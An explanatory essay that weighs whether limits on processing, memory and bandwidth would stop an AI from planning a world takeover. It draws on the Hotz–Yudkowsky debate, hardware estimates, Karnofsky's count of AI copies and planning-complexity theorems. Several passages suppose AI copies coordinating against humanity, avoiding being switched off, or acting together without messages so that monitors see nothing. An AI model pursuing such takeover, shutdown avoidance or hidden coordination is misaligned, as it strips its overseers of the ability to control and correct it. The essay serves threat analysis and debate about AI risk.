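# Whether limits on computing would stop an AI from planning to take over the world

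## What the question asks and the argument in outline

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the risk similarly, as the possibility that an advanced AI has goals at odds with humanity's and the power to overcome humanity. In most accounts of a takeover, the AI plans by working out which actions would bring it power and how people would react. Some sceptics think such planning would take too much computing to be possible. They argue that planning in the real world requires modelling it, and that the world is too big for any machine to model in a useful time. Their opponents answer that no planner has ever had a full model of the world, and that rough models plus feedback are enough.

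### The debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky

The best-known public version of the dispute was a 90-minute YouTube debate between George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky on 15 August 2023, moderated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Hotz is a programmer known for breaking the software locks on the iPhone and reverse engineering the PlayStation 3. At the time he ran comma.ai, a self-driving software company. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and has long argued that machines much smarter than people would probably kill them. He and Nate Soares made that case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

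At the start, Hotz accepted that an AI could improve its own design, and that a very capable AI could have more or less any goal. He denied that an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful just by running on a server farm, and then invent microscopic machines that kill everyone. He said that inventing them is a hard search problem. The day after the debate, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, compared such a search to cracking a modern encryption key, which nobody expects even a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to manage. During the debate, Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs neither godlike powers nor a solution to quantum theory, only a big enough gap between itself and humanity. When Hotz insisted that the search was hard, Yudkowsky kept asking why, and they did not resolve the point.

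Hotz and Yudkowsky clashed directly over the amount of computing. Hotz pointed out that humans together still have far more of it than machines do. He put the totals at 160,000 zettaflops for people and 2 for machines, a zettaflop being a thousand billion billion operations per second. Machines would need sixteen more doublings to catch up, which would take about 64 years at the four years per doubling he assumed. (His own inputs give a shorter wait. If each year's production adds a quarter to the stock and this compounds, the stock doubles in just over three years, and machines catch up in about 50.) Yudkowsky granted that humans have more but called the comparison misleading, because people pool their brainpower so badly. They had already argued over the game in which Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide crowd that voted on its chess moves. Hotz thought the crowd would have won with more practice.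 Yudkowsky answered that no crowd, however practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. The disagreement is large because Hotz's comparison treats humans and machines as equally good at working together. If pooling brains adds little, the human total has little bearing on who would win.

For much of the rest, Hotz and Yudkowsky answered different questions. Hotz cared about speed. An economy that doubled every day would frighten him, but one that doubled every two years sounded wonderful. Yudkowsky was reluctant to rely on FOOM, slang for an AI that improves itself to vast superiority almost at once, and Hotz took this as a concession. Yudkowsky did not concede the point, but said his case didn't need it because how far AIs surpass people matters however long that takes. Hotz also seemed to think that refuting one step in a story of how an AI wins would show that people are safe,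 whereas Yudkowsky thought an AI could win without many of those steps. By the end they were arguing about whether AIs could trust one another enough to cooperate, which Hotz thought impossible. That issue is mostly separate from how much computing anyone has.

Two viewers' criticisms of the debate between George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky seem fair. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the two never isolated their disagreements. Another viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thought they passed over FOOM too quickly and that Hotz treated ignorance about timing as evidence that the danger was decades away.

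### The basic terms, in a delivery round

A dispatcher at a courier firm with one van and 20 parcels has to choose the order of the stops. This is planning, which means choosing actions by their predicted results. She makes the predictions using a table of driving times between addresses, perhaps with a correction for rush hour. The table is her world model, and it leaves out nearly everything about the city.

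Compute is the number of elementary operations a machine can perform, per second or in total. A route with twenty stops has about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 77 years to check them all. But a 1962 method works out the quickest way to cover each small group of stops, stores it, and builds longer routes from the stored ones. It finds the same best route in roughly 400 million steps, which take less than half a second at a billion steps a second.

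The method saves computation but uses more memory, the room a machine has for holding data. With 20 addresses it stores about 20 million intermediate results. With 30 it stores about 32 billion, and an ordinary laptop runs out of memory long before the running time becomes a problem for the dispatcher. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between the memory and the processor. If the stored results arrive too slowly, a fast processor sits idle. Latency is the delay before a signal or an answer arrives. If a driver reports a closed bridge and the depot takes five minutes to notice the message, a connection that carries more data won't shorten the wait.

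When the answer comes, the dispatcher changes the route. Because she can replan, she doesn't have to predict in the morning that the bridge will be closed. Her route also only has to deliver the parcels by six o'clock, or beat another firm's route if they're after the same customers, rather than be the best possible.

### The argument from computing, in five steps

Shortly before the debate, geohot (2023) had put the computing argument in writing. He started from Go, the board game at which programs became superhuman by playing against themselves. Imagine filling the universe with tiny Go boards, he suggested, and you can see that the universe is more complex than Go by a difference of kind. The rules of Go also contain no computers, while a model of the real world has to include other computers, some of which may be busy modelling the modeller (he used stock-market traders as his example).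 A general argument of this type, with every step showing, goes as follows:

1. A takeover needs a plan.
2. A plan needs predictions of how the world will respond.
3. Those predictions need a detailed world model.
4. Such a model costs more compute, memory or bandwidth than an AI could have in the time available.
5. So no AI could plan a takeover in practice.

The five-step version makes a stronger claim than anything Hotz wrote, because it is meant to rule out a takeover by any AI. It fails if any one of its four premises is false. Hotz's point was relative and relied on many owners sharing the world's compute. He allowed that the outcome would be unpredictable if one group alone found a trick that made compute astronomically more efficient.

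Even the premise that looks safest, that a takeover needs a plan, does not cover every case. People could gradually hand over work and decisions until they could no longer take them back, without any AI having planned it. Hotz himself expected machines to take over the world's work slowly, and he said in the debate that his actual worry was AIs that give people everything they ever wanted. It is debatable whether such a handover would be against human wishes.

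The record of forecasting people and societies bears on premise 2, that a plan needs predictions of how the world will respond. That record gives some idea of how much anyone can predict and how far planners get with poor forecasts.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that a planner needs a detailed model. geohot remarked that almost nothing that predicts the world works at the level of atoms. He meant to show how different the world is from Go, where programs do track every stone. But the remark also counts against him, because it means that useful prediction doesn't require modelling atoms, and he added that his own company uses learned world models. Research on planning with incomplete models bears directly on premise 3, as does chaos, the exponential growth of small errors in a system that follows fixed laws. Chaos limits what any planner can foresee, but it also means that extra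 detail eventually stops improving predictions much, which weakens the claim that planners need more of it.

Three kinds of evidence bear on Premise 4, which concerns how much computing is needed. The first is the physics of processors and memory. The second is complexity theory, the mathematics of how the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Writing for the company Pebblebed in April 2026, Keith Adams argued that intractable problems, which are solvable in principle but need an amount of computing that grows too fast to be practical, occur so often in ordinary life that they will limit AIs just as they limit people. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity results place no practical bound on what an AI can do, because they mainly concern methods that solve every instance of a problem. The third comes from markets and other contests, where the computing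 needed for a good enough model rises as rivals buy more compute.

The conclusion also depends on how good a takeover plan would have to be. If a rough plan would be enough, it hardly matters how much computing a perfect one would take.

### What the other side claims

People who reject the argument believe that performance depends on algorithms, abstractions and data as well as on raw processing. They don't usually believe that an AI could simulate the world. The two ways of routing the van illustrate the role of algorithms. The stock example for abstractions and data is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from shapes that scientists had already measured and does not solve the underlying quantum physics. In the debate, Hotz stressed that AlphaFold depended on data and did not reason from first principles, while Yudkowsky stressed that the existing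 data was enough and nobody had to run new experiments.

Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that critics who argue from complexity theory ignore constant factors, extra resources and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A constant factor is a fixed multiple of speed. Complexity theorists normally disregard it because it doesn't change how fast the computing time grows with the size of the problem, but a planner that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponents would still have an advantage over them.

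AlphaFold is an easier case than a takeover, though, because it could learn from many solved proteins, whereas an AI would have no examples of successful world takeovers. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make this point more generally in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. A chess program can try a move, see what follows and put the pieces back, but nobody can reset the real world in this way. And if every step of a long plan may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward, and so of learning from it, shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, a plan of 50 steps succeeds about once in 200 attempts. This makes it hard to train a system on long plans, but a system could still learn on short tasks and then string them together. Barak and Edelman allow that systems which learned that way may go on to act over long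 periods.

The other half of the reply is that, to take over, an AI needs only an advantage over the humans and machines that oppose it. It doesn't have to predict the world well if they predict it worse.

Someone can accept all this without expecting a takeover. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that view doesn't depend on a shortage of compute.

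### Omniscience, better planning and winning

People arguing about AI's limits often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that an AI cannot be omniscient, that it cannot plan much better than humans, and that it cannot plan well enough to take over the world.

The claim about omniscience is about as secure as anything in this area. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence with unlimited compute, memory and bandwidth, subject only to the laws of physics. It still could not make some predictions, because tiny uncertainties that no instrument can remove grow until they make the forecast useless. Since this machine has unlimited compute, the result does not support the idea that compute is the limiting factor. Heninger and Johnson also say that many tasks leave ample room for a machine to outdo people. A commenter on the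 forum LessWrong objected that the essay conflates the two questions, and that a system which had to solve a problem would come up with a plan that doesn't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

Whether an AI could be much better than humans at planning is an open question. Barak and Edelman doubt it for long-range strategy, where they expect extra information processing to bring diminishing returns. They cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, members of parliament about 0.7, and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% if raw brainpower made great strategists, and that companies pay their chiefs enough to attract such people. But these scores compare humans with other humans inside a narrow range, and a difference in intelligence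 that hardly matters within that range could matter a great deal far outside it.

Winning also depends on the opposition. A planner no better than a competent general might win if its opponents are slow, divided or unaware of the contest, and a much better planner might lose if they have enough resources. Barak and Edelman think the useful comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have powerful AI tools of their own, and they expect the AI to have no decisive edge. A reader replied under their essay that an AI has to find only one strategy that humans can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. That is a lot to ask when they claim only that they are more likely right than wrong, but it is reasonable to ask of the five-step argument, which concludes that no AI could succeed.

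### How long is "the time available"?

Sceptics who say that an AI couldn't plan a takeover on practical timescales may mean the time it has to compute the plan, or the time the plan has to cover. These can differ enormously. An AI might have a week to think before its owners replace it, but need a plan that runs for ten years.

If the whole takeover attempt lasts only days, the AI has time for only a limited amount of computing, but its forecasts are at their most accurate. Heninger and Johnson note that weather simulations do well for a few days but become useless after about ten, when the historical average for the place is more accurate.

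Over years, the AI can act, watch what happens and keep computing while the plan runs, but forecasts made at the start are poor. Barak and Edelman have this timescale in mind, with steps such as founding companies and winning political campaigns in several countries. Over several decades, total compute looks like the weakest obstacle, since even on Hotz's slow estimate the world's machines come to match all human brains combined. But neither the AI nor its opponents can make detailed forecasts that far ahead. Because compute is scarcest over days and foresight is scarcest over decades, a sceptic has to pick one timescale and argue on it.

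## How much processing, memory and bandwidth an AI could have

To test premise 4, that a detailed world model would take too much compute, memory or bandwidth, we need to know roughly how much of each an AI could have. Physics sets upper limits, but today's machines are so far below them that money, electricity and the speed of memory chips matter much more.

### The physical ceilings

In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit (a single 0 or 1). It is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit takes energy because the information in it has to go somewhere, and when it goes into the random motion of molecules it becomes heat. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes how a computer can avoid this minimum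 by working in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so need not give off heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can be done this way. Real computers make errors, though, and correcting them means erasing bits.

The limits on speed come from quantum mechanics. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h bits per second, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Lloyd used a later theorem, under which a system with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Lloyd called a one-kilogram, one-litre computer running at this limit the "ultimate laptop" and estimated that it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Nobody is going to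 build one, because its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion and removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit per atomic nucleus could still perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures data centres in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. It expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to be the largest site by this measure from July 2026, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 second in power capacity, at 946 megawatts, behind the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts. The table shows how many orders of magnitude, or factors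 of ten, separate Colossus 2 from each ceiling.

| Ceiling | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude above Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum, with 946 megawatts to spend | 3 × 10²⁹ bit erasures | 8 |
| Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 19 |
| Bremermann's limit for a kilogram | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 29 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 29 |

These gaps are somewhat too big, because a chip performs perhaps a thousand single-bit operations to multiply and add two 8-bit numbers. Correcting for this subtracts about three from each figure in the last column. By the corrected figures, conventional chips could become about 100,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's minimum.

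Roberts calculates in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that about 10³⁷ GPUs (the type of chip that runs most AI) would collapse into a black hole. The arithmetic is correct, but the example is a joke, and other obstacles come much sooner. He expects silicon transistors to shrink by only another factor of four before heat makes them unreliable. He also calculates that eight million GPUs would cost about $500 billion and draw as much power as New York City at its summer peak. The Colossus 2 data center already has about a seventh of that much hardware. Roberts thinks physical limits matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to those who imagine a very transformative technology.

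The speed of light is the one physical limit that already affects engineers. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, which is about one tick of a processor's clock. A signal in optical fibre needs about 100 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, so the farthest parts of an AI spread over the whole planet could exchange messages about five times a second.

The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a memory that stored one bit about each of them, using one atom per bit, would have to be as big as the Earth. If planning required a model that detailed, premise 4 would be true. Everything below is about what an AI could do with rougher models.

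### Processing

Nobody knows how much processing human-level planning takes, but the brain gives a rough idea. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) a computer would need to do tasks as well as a brain does. He considered four methods and consulted more than 30 experts. One method was to estimate the processing needed to reproduce the signals between neurons, and the learning that changes those signals, in enough detail to match the brain's performance. That gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he argued that the brain's other processes wouldn't add much. In his summary of the report for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough.

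If 10¹⁵ is right, one H100 has the processing power of one or two brains. At the top of the range, 10¹⁷, it would take about 50 chips to match a single brain, and at the bottom one chip would match 200. This 10,000-fold uncertainty doesn't change the answer here, because Colossus 2 has more than a million chips, which would match 22,000 brains even at the top of the range.

All of this assumes that somebody has the right software, since fast hardware isn't enough to produce good plans. But human brains do put an upper limit on how much processing good planning can require, because every takeover of a country was planned by people, usually a few dozen of them. Nobody has ever seized the whole world, so a sceptic could claim that doing so needs vastly more processing than taking over a country, but they would need an argument for that claim.

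### Memory

An AI could store the text of its conversations with half the world on twenty large hard drives. Four billion conversations at 100 kilobytes each (about 17,000 words) take 400 terabytes. One sceptical argument is that an AI without much memory couldn't talk to that many people at once because it couldn't keep track of the conversations, but as a claim about storage this is wrong by a wide margin.

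Conversations in progress take up far more memory. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the conversation, it keeps intermediate results in the fast memory next to the processor to avoid recomputing them. In economical designs, these take up tens of kilobytes per token, or about a gigabyte for 100 kilobytes of text. Four billion live conversations of that length would need 4 exabytes (4 billion gigabytes). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so they would need 50 million H100s. Epoch AI puts all the AI chips sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The sceptic is therefore right that no AI could currently answer four billion people in the same second.

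But people don't all talk at once. If each of the four billion spent 20 minutes a day talking to the AI, spread evenly round the clock, about 56 million would be talking at any given time. Their conversations would take up 56 petabytes (56 million gigabytes) of memory, and Colossus 2 would have 88 petabytes if it consisted entirely of H100s. The system would move everyone else's conversations to the hard drives and rebuild the intermediate results when they came back, which would take some extra processing.

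The storage needed for a world model can be estimated in the same way. A megabyte of notes on every living person, which is more than most people's friends could write about them, adds up to 8 petabytes. An AI could store these notes, but it would have trouble getting them and knowing which were true. Exact simulation of matter can require more memory than any computer could have, so it belongs with the hard problems of complexity theory.

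### Bandwidth inside the machine

When a language model writes, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A model with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fills 70 of the 80 gigabytes on an H100. The chip has to read every weight for each new token, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes about 0.07 milliseconds. So the processor is idle more than 99% of the time, and making it ten times faster would barely raise the model's maximum speed of 48 tokens, or around 36 words, a second.

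Operators get around this by batching, which means writing the next token of many conversations each time the chip reads the weights. One H100 can do the arithmetic for about 300 conversations in the time it takes to read the weights, so in principle it could serve 300 people at nearly the speed of one. In practice it has room for only ten, because each conversation takes up a gigabyte of memory and 10 gigabytes are left over. The chip also has to read the conversations' stored results at every step. In total, it writes about 420 tokens a second.

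Eight H100s sharing one copy of the model do much better. They have 570 gigabytes left over, so they can serve 570 conversations and write about 24,000 tokens a second, seven times as many per chip, not counting the time they spend passing data to each other. Batching therefore eases the shortage of bandwidth but makes memory the limit.

Each of the 570 conversations still receives only about 42 tokens a second, though. To speed up a long chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before, the operator can give it all eight chips, so that each chip reads an eighth of the weights. That would raise the speed to at most about 380 tokens a second. Adding more chips helps less and less, because the chips have to exchange results for every token and that delay doesn't shrink.

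### Bandwidth between machines, and between people

Roberts points out that latency rises as clusters get bigger, because the typical distance between chips grows with the square root of the area a cluster covers. By Epoch AI's definition, a data centre may consist of several buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. A signal crosses 10 kilometres of fibre in about 50 microseconds, but takes hundreds of times longer to cross a continent.

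The amount of data is the bigger problem when operators train one model at several sites. If the model has a trillion weights and the sites exchange a two-byte update for each, 2 terabytes have to cross the link every time, which takes 16 seconds at a terabit per second. The operators then have to pay for faster links or exchange updates less often. According to Epoch AI, clusters that span several campuses are still uncommon, although companies have shown that they work at scales below the largest.

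Separate copies of a trained model need much less bandwidth between them. One copy can send another a 100-kilobyte report over an ordinary gigabit connection in under a millisecond, plus the travel time. An AI could therefore benefit from extra computers on the far end of an internet connection by running a whole copy on each machine that has room for it. Some sceptics argue that it would gain little because the connection is so much slower than the links inside a data centre, but this objection applies only to splitting one model across those computers.

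People are slower than any of these links. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the information in human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. At that rate, everything that four billion people type, say or do comes to 40 gigabits per second, which one optical fibre can carry. Recordings of those people would take up thousands of times more, because a camera also records their surroundings. Even so, an AI that dealt with people would spend far more time waiting for their answers than for the data to arrive.

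### How many copies could run at once

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky used estimates of this type to argue that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat them if there were enough AIs. He assumed that somebody builds the first human-level AI around 2036, that training it takes far more computing power than running it, and that its owner can then use the training hardware to run copies. On these assumptions, he calculated that the owner could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

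The calculation is a single division:

copies = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

A training run of about 10³¹ operations uses as much computation as running 300 million copies for a year (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds), with each copy using Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Current hardware gives a much smaller number. Training a model on all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at peak speed would use about 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations, enough to run 600,000 copies for a year. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each copy gives between 60 million and 6,000 copies. Real chips don't run at peak speed for long, so all of these figures are somewhat high.

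The shortfall against Karnofsky's training run is a factor of about 500. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. At that rate, closing the gap would take about five years, which would be earlier than Karnofsky's date of 2036. But Epoch AI fitted its trend to only ten data points, and it expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

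One can also estimate the number of copies from how language models run in practice. With eight H100s for every 570 conversations, a site the size of Colossus 2 could run about 78 million copies of the 70-billion-weight model at once, each writing about 42 tokens a second. If the model had ten times as many weights but still needed one gigabyte per conversation, the site could run about 40 million. Both counts are far above the 2.2 million that the brain comparison gives for the same site at any one moment. The difference depends mostly on how large a model has to be to do a person's work, which nobody knows for the kind of work a takeover would involve. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a leading model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

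Even the low counts seem to weaken premise 4, since 600,000 full-time planners could do a lot of planning. But Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on his assumptions that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other, and on his view that they could find ways to avoid being switched off. It isn't obvious that anyone, human or AI, could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new staff within a year. Hotz and Yudkowsky clashed over this problem of pooling brainpower, which applies to AIs too. Copies of one model probably communicate better than strangers do, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. The count also leaves open who would own the hardware.

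### Is there a safe level of hardware?

If premise 4 were true, a dangerous AI would need more powerful hardware than exists today. Several people have tried to estimate the minimum it would need, usually because they want governments to ban anything above that level. They are mostly concerned with AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

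*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* ranks computers from safe to dangerous. It rates the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, as almost certainly safe. That memory couldn't hold an uncompressed vocabulary of 20,000 words, or a simulation of a cube with ten molecules along each side, which needs 72 kilobytes at 72 bytes per molecule. The essay rates the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975, as "probably safe", because programmers have had machines of that power for decades without producing an AGI. It rates the Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized hobbyist's computer, as "unknown", and IBM's Watson from 2011 as "probably dangerous", because Watson could have trained one of Google's large chatbot models in under a year. It rates any of the ten largest supercomputers of 2023 as almost certainly dangerous, because such a machine has about three times the processing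 that one estimate gives for emulating a brain. The almost certainly dangerous machine is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the Commodore 64.

Yudkowsky's guesses are lower. According to the same essay, he has suggested that a 1995 home computer could run a human-level AGI if people wrote the program, and that an Intel 286, a processor from the early 1980s, could run one if a superintelligence wrote it. Home computers of the late 1990s were about as fast as a Cray-1, so he puts the dangerous level of computing power at or below that of the Cray-1, which the essay treats as probably safe.

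The estimates differ largely because Yudkowsky is guessing at the best program anyone could write, while the essay's case for the Cray-1 depends on the programs people have written so far. Fifty years without an AGI on such machines is decent evidence that people won't stumble on one, but weak evidence that no such program exists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also proposed a limit, which *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* reports as a restriction on chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, or on hardware that can do 15,840 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) or more. That is the combined 16-bit speed of 16 H100s. The essay suggests that the limit is probably meant to prevent superintelligence, since its author thinks a good personal computer could already run an AGI.

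A limit could also make matters worse, according to the essay. An AGI that avoids harming people presumably needs more hardware than one that doesn't, because someone could delete the part that prevents harm and get a smaller program. A limit set between the two levels would permit only the harmful kind. A commenter answered that a randomly built superintelligence would almost never be ethical anyway, so the gap hardly matters. Another pointed out that the amount of hardware an ethical AGI needs should fall as researchers learn how to build one. The author replied that he meant the minimum for any possible technology, which is a fixed number that may be impossible to find out.

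There is little evidence for any of these thresholds, and the people who propose them were already worried about AI. Still, a sceptic who relies on premise 4 has to claim that a dangerous AI would need more computing power than Colossus 2, whose peak 8-bit speed is about 36,000 times that of the supercomputer at the top of the essay's list. The brain is better evidence than any of the rankings, and it supports the same conclusion.

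### Which resource runs out first

Which resource limits an AI depends on the task. Processing power is the limit in training and in reading long documents, because the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can reason in a single long chain. The size of fast memory limits how many conversations or copies can run at once. If operators run one model across distant sites, the links between the sites are the limit.

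Planning a takeover would probably combine long reasoning with many copies of the AI checking alternatives, so memory capacity and bandwidth would limit it before processing did, though not by much. At 42 tokens a second, a single chain of reasoning produces about 25 million tokens in a week, as much text as 190 books, but whether that text contains a workable plan depends on how capable the model is.

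Hardware matters less when a plan depends on events outside the data centre. Amodei qualifies his own estimate of an AI's speed by noting that it may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond. For example, if the next step depends on a reply from a ministry that takes three weeks to answer letters, faster memory won't make the reply arrive sooner.

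## Whether hard computational problems rule out useful plans

More hardware usually allows more planning, but for some problems it helps very little. Suppose a plan involves 100 yes-or-no choices and the only way to find a good combination is to check them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. If Colossus 2 checked one per operation, it would need 18 years. With 110 choices it would need about 19,000 years, and doubling the hardware would allow only one more choice in the same time. Sceptics who appeal to complexity theory think that planning a takeover is like this. If they are right, premise 4 would be true however many data centres anyone built.

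### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size, n. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list and finding the quickest route between two addresses are both in P.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a delivery round shorter than 80 kilometres?" is in NP, because a computer can quickly add up the distances on a proposed round. Finding such a round may be much harder than checking it. The delivery question is also NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP,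 whether or not it is in NP itself.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It includes all of NP, which includes all of P. Nearly all specialists believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

An intractable problem can be solved in principle but would take too much time or memory. An uncomputable problem is one that no program can solve in every case, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Sceptics sometimes call a takeover plan "incomputable" when they only mean that working it out would take too long. Some planning problems are uncomputable. For instance, no program can always determine whether a planner with incomplete information and no end date can reach a given score. But if a plan has a deadline and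 a finite list of possible actions and observations, a computer could in principle try every possibility, so sceptics have to argue that the problem is intractable.

In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye infers from Rice's theorem, a result about uncomputability, that a superintelligence could predict another one only by simulating it. The theorem shows that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, but it doesn't rule out methods that work for particular programs. Programmers often prove things about specific ones, and a chess player can predict, without running Stockfish, that it will take an undefended queen.

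### Theorems about planning

The simplest standard model of planning is STRIPS, named after a program that researchers wrote for a robot around 1970. It has a list of conditions that are either true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For example, moving toy block C from block A to the table requires that C is on A and that nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A.

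Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Bylander also showed that STRIPS actions can simulate any computer with limited memory, one step at a time, so a planner that was fast on every STRIPS problem could also quickly predict what any such computer would do. The problem is still NP-hard when each action has only one precondition and one postcondition. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, report that it is unknown whether this restricted version is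 harder than NP.

Some kinds of planning are much easier. The toy blocks are one example, since a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. But finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard. An AI that wanted power would presumably settle for a plan that works, so the difficulty of finding the best one wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

STRIPS assumes that the planner knows exactly what state the world is in. If actions have uncertain results but the planner can still see the state at every step, the planning problem is in P. With at most K states, K actions and K steps, planning takes about K⁴ operations. Planning becomes far harder when the planner sees only clues to the state, as when a parent has to guess whether a baby is hungry from its fussiness and the time since its last feed. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov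 decision process, or POMDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving a POMDP with a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The best next action can depend on everything the planner has done and seen so far, and with ten actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories after 20 steps.

Planning for several agents who see different things is harder still. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with two or more such agents the problem is complete for NEXP, a class known to contain problems outside P. No polynomial-time method can solve it, even if P equals NP, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This would matter to AI copies that had to act together without talking, perhaps because people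 were monitoring their messages, and the theorem applies just as much to the people trying to stop them. Copies that can share everything they see count as a single planner, so the theorem would not cover them.

For POMDPs, settling for an approximate answer only partly avoids the difficulty. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) showed that for several versions of the problem, fast methods cannot, or very probably cannot, guarantee a result close to the best, so a designer has to choose between speed and that guarantee.

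But all of this concerns the worst case, and the worst cases here are strange. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, point out that in the simpler of the 1987 proofs the planner gets no observations of the hidden state at all. They asked what happens if observations are at least somewhat informative. Their condition is that for any two beliefs b and b′ about the state,

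‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁

where O is the table of how likely each observation is in each state. In words, if two beliefs differ, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction γ as much. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. Under this condition a planner can get close to the best result in quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n to the power log n. For n = 100 that is about 2 × 10¹³, against 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ.

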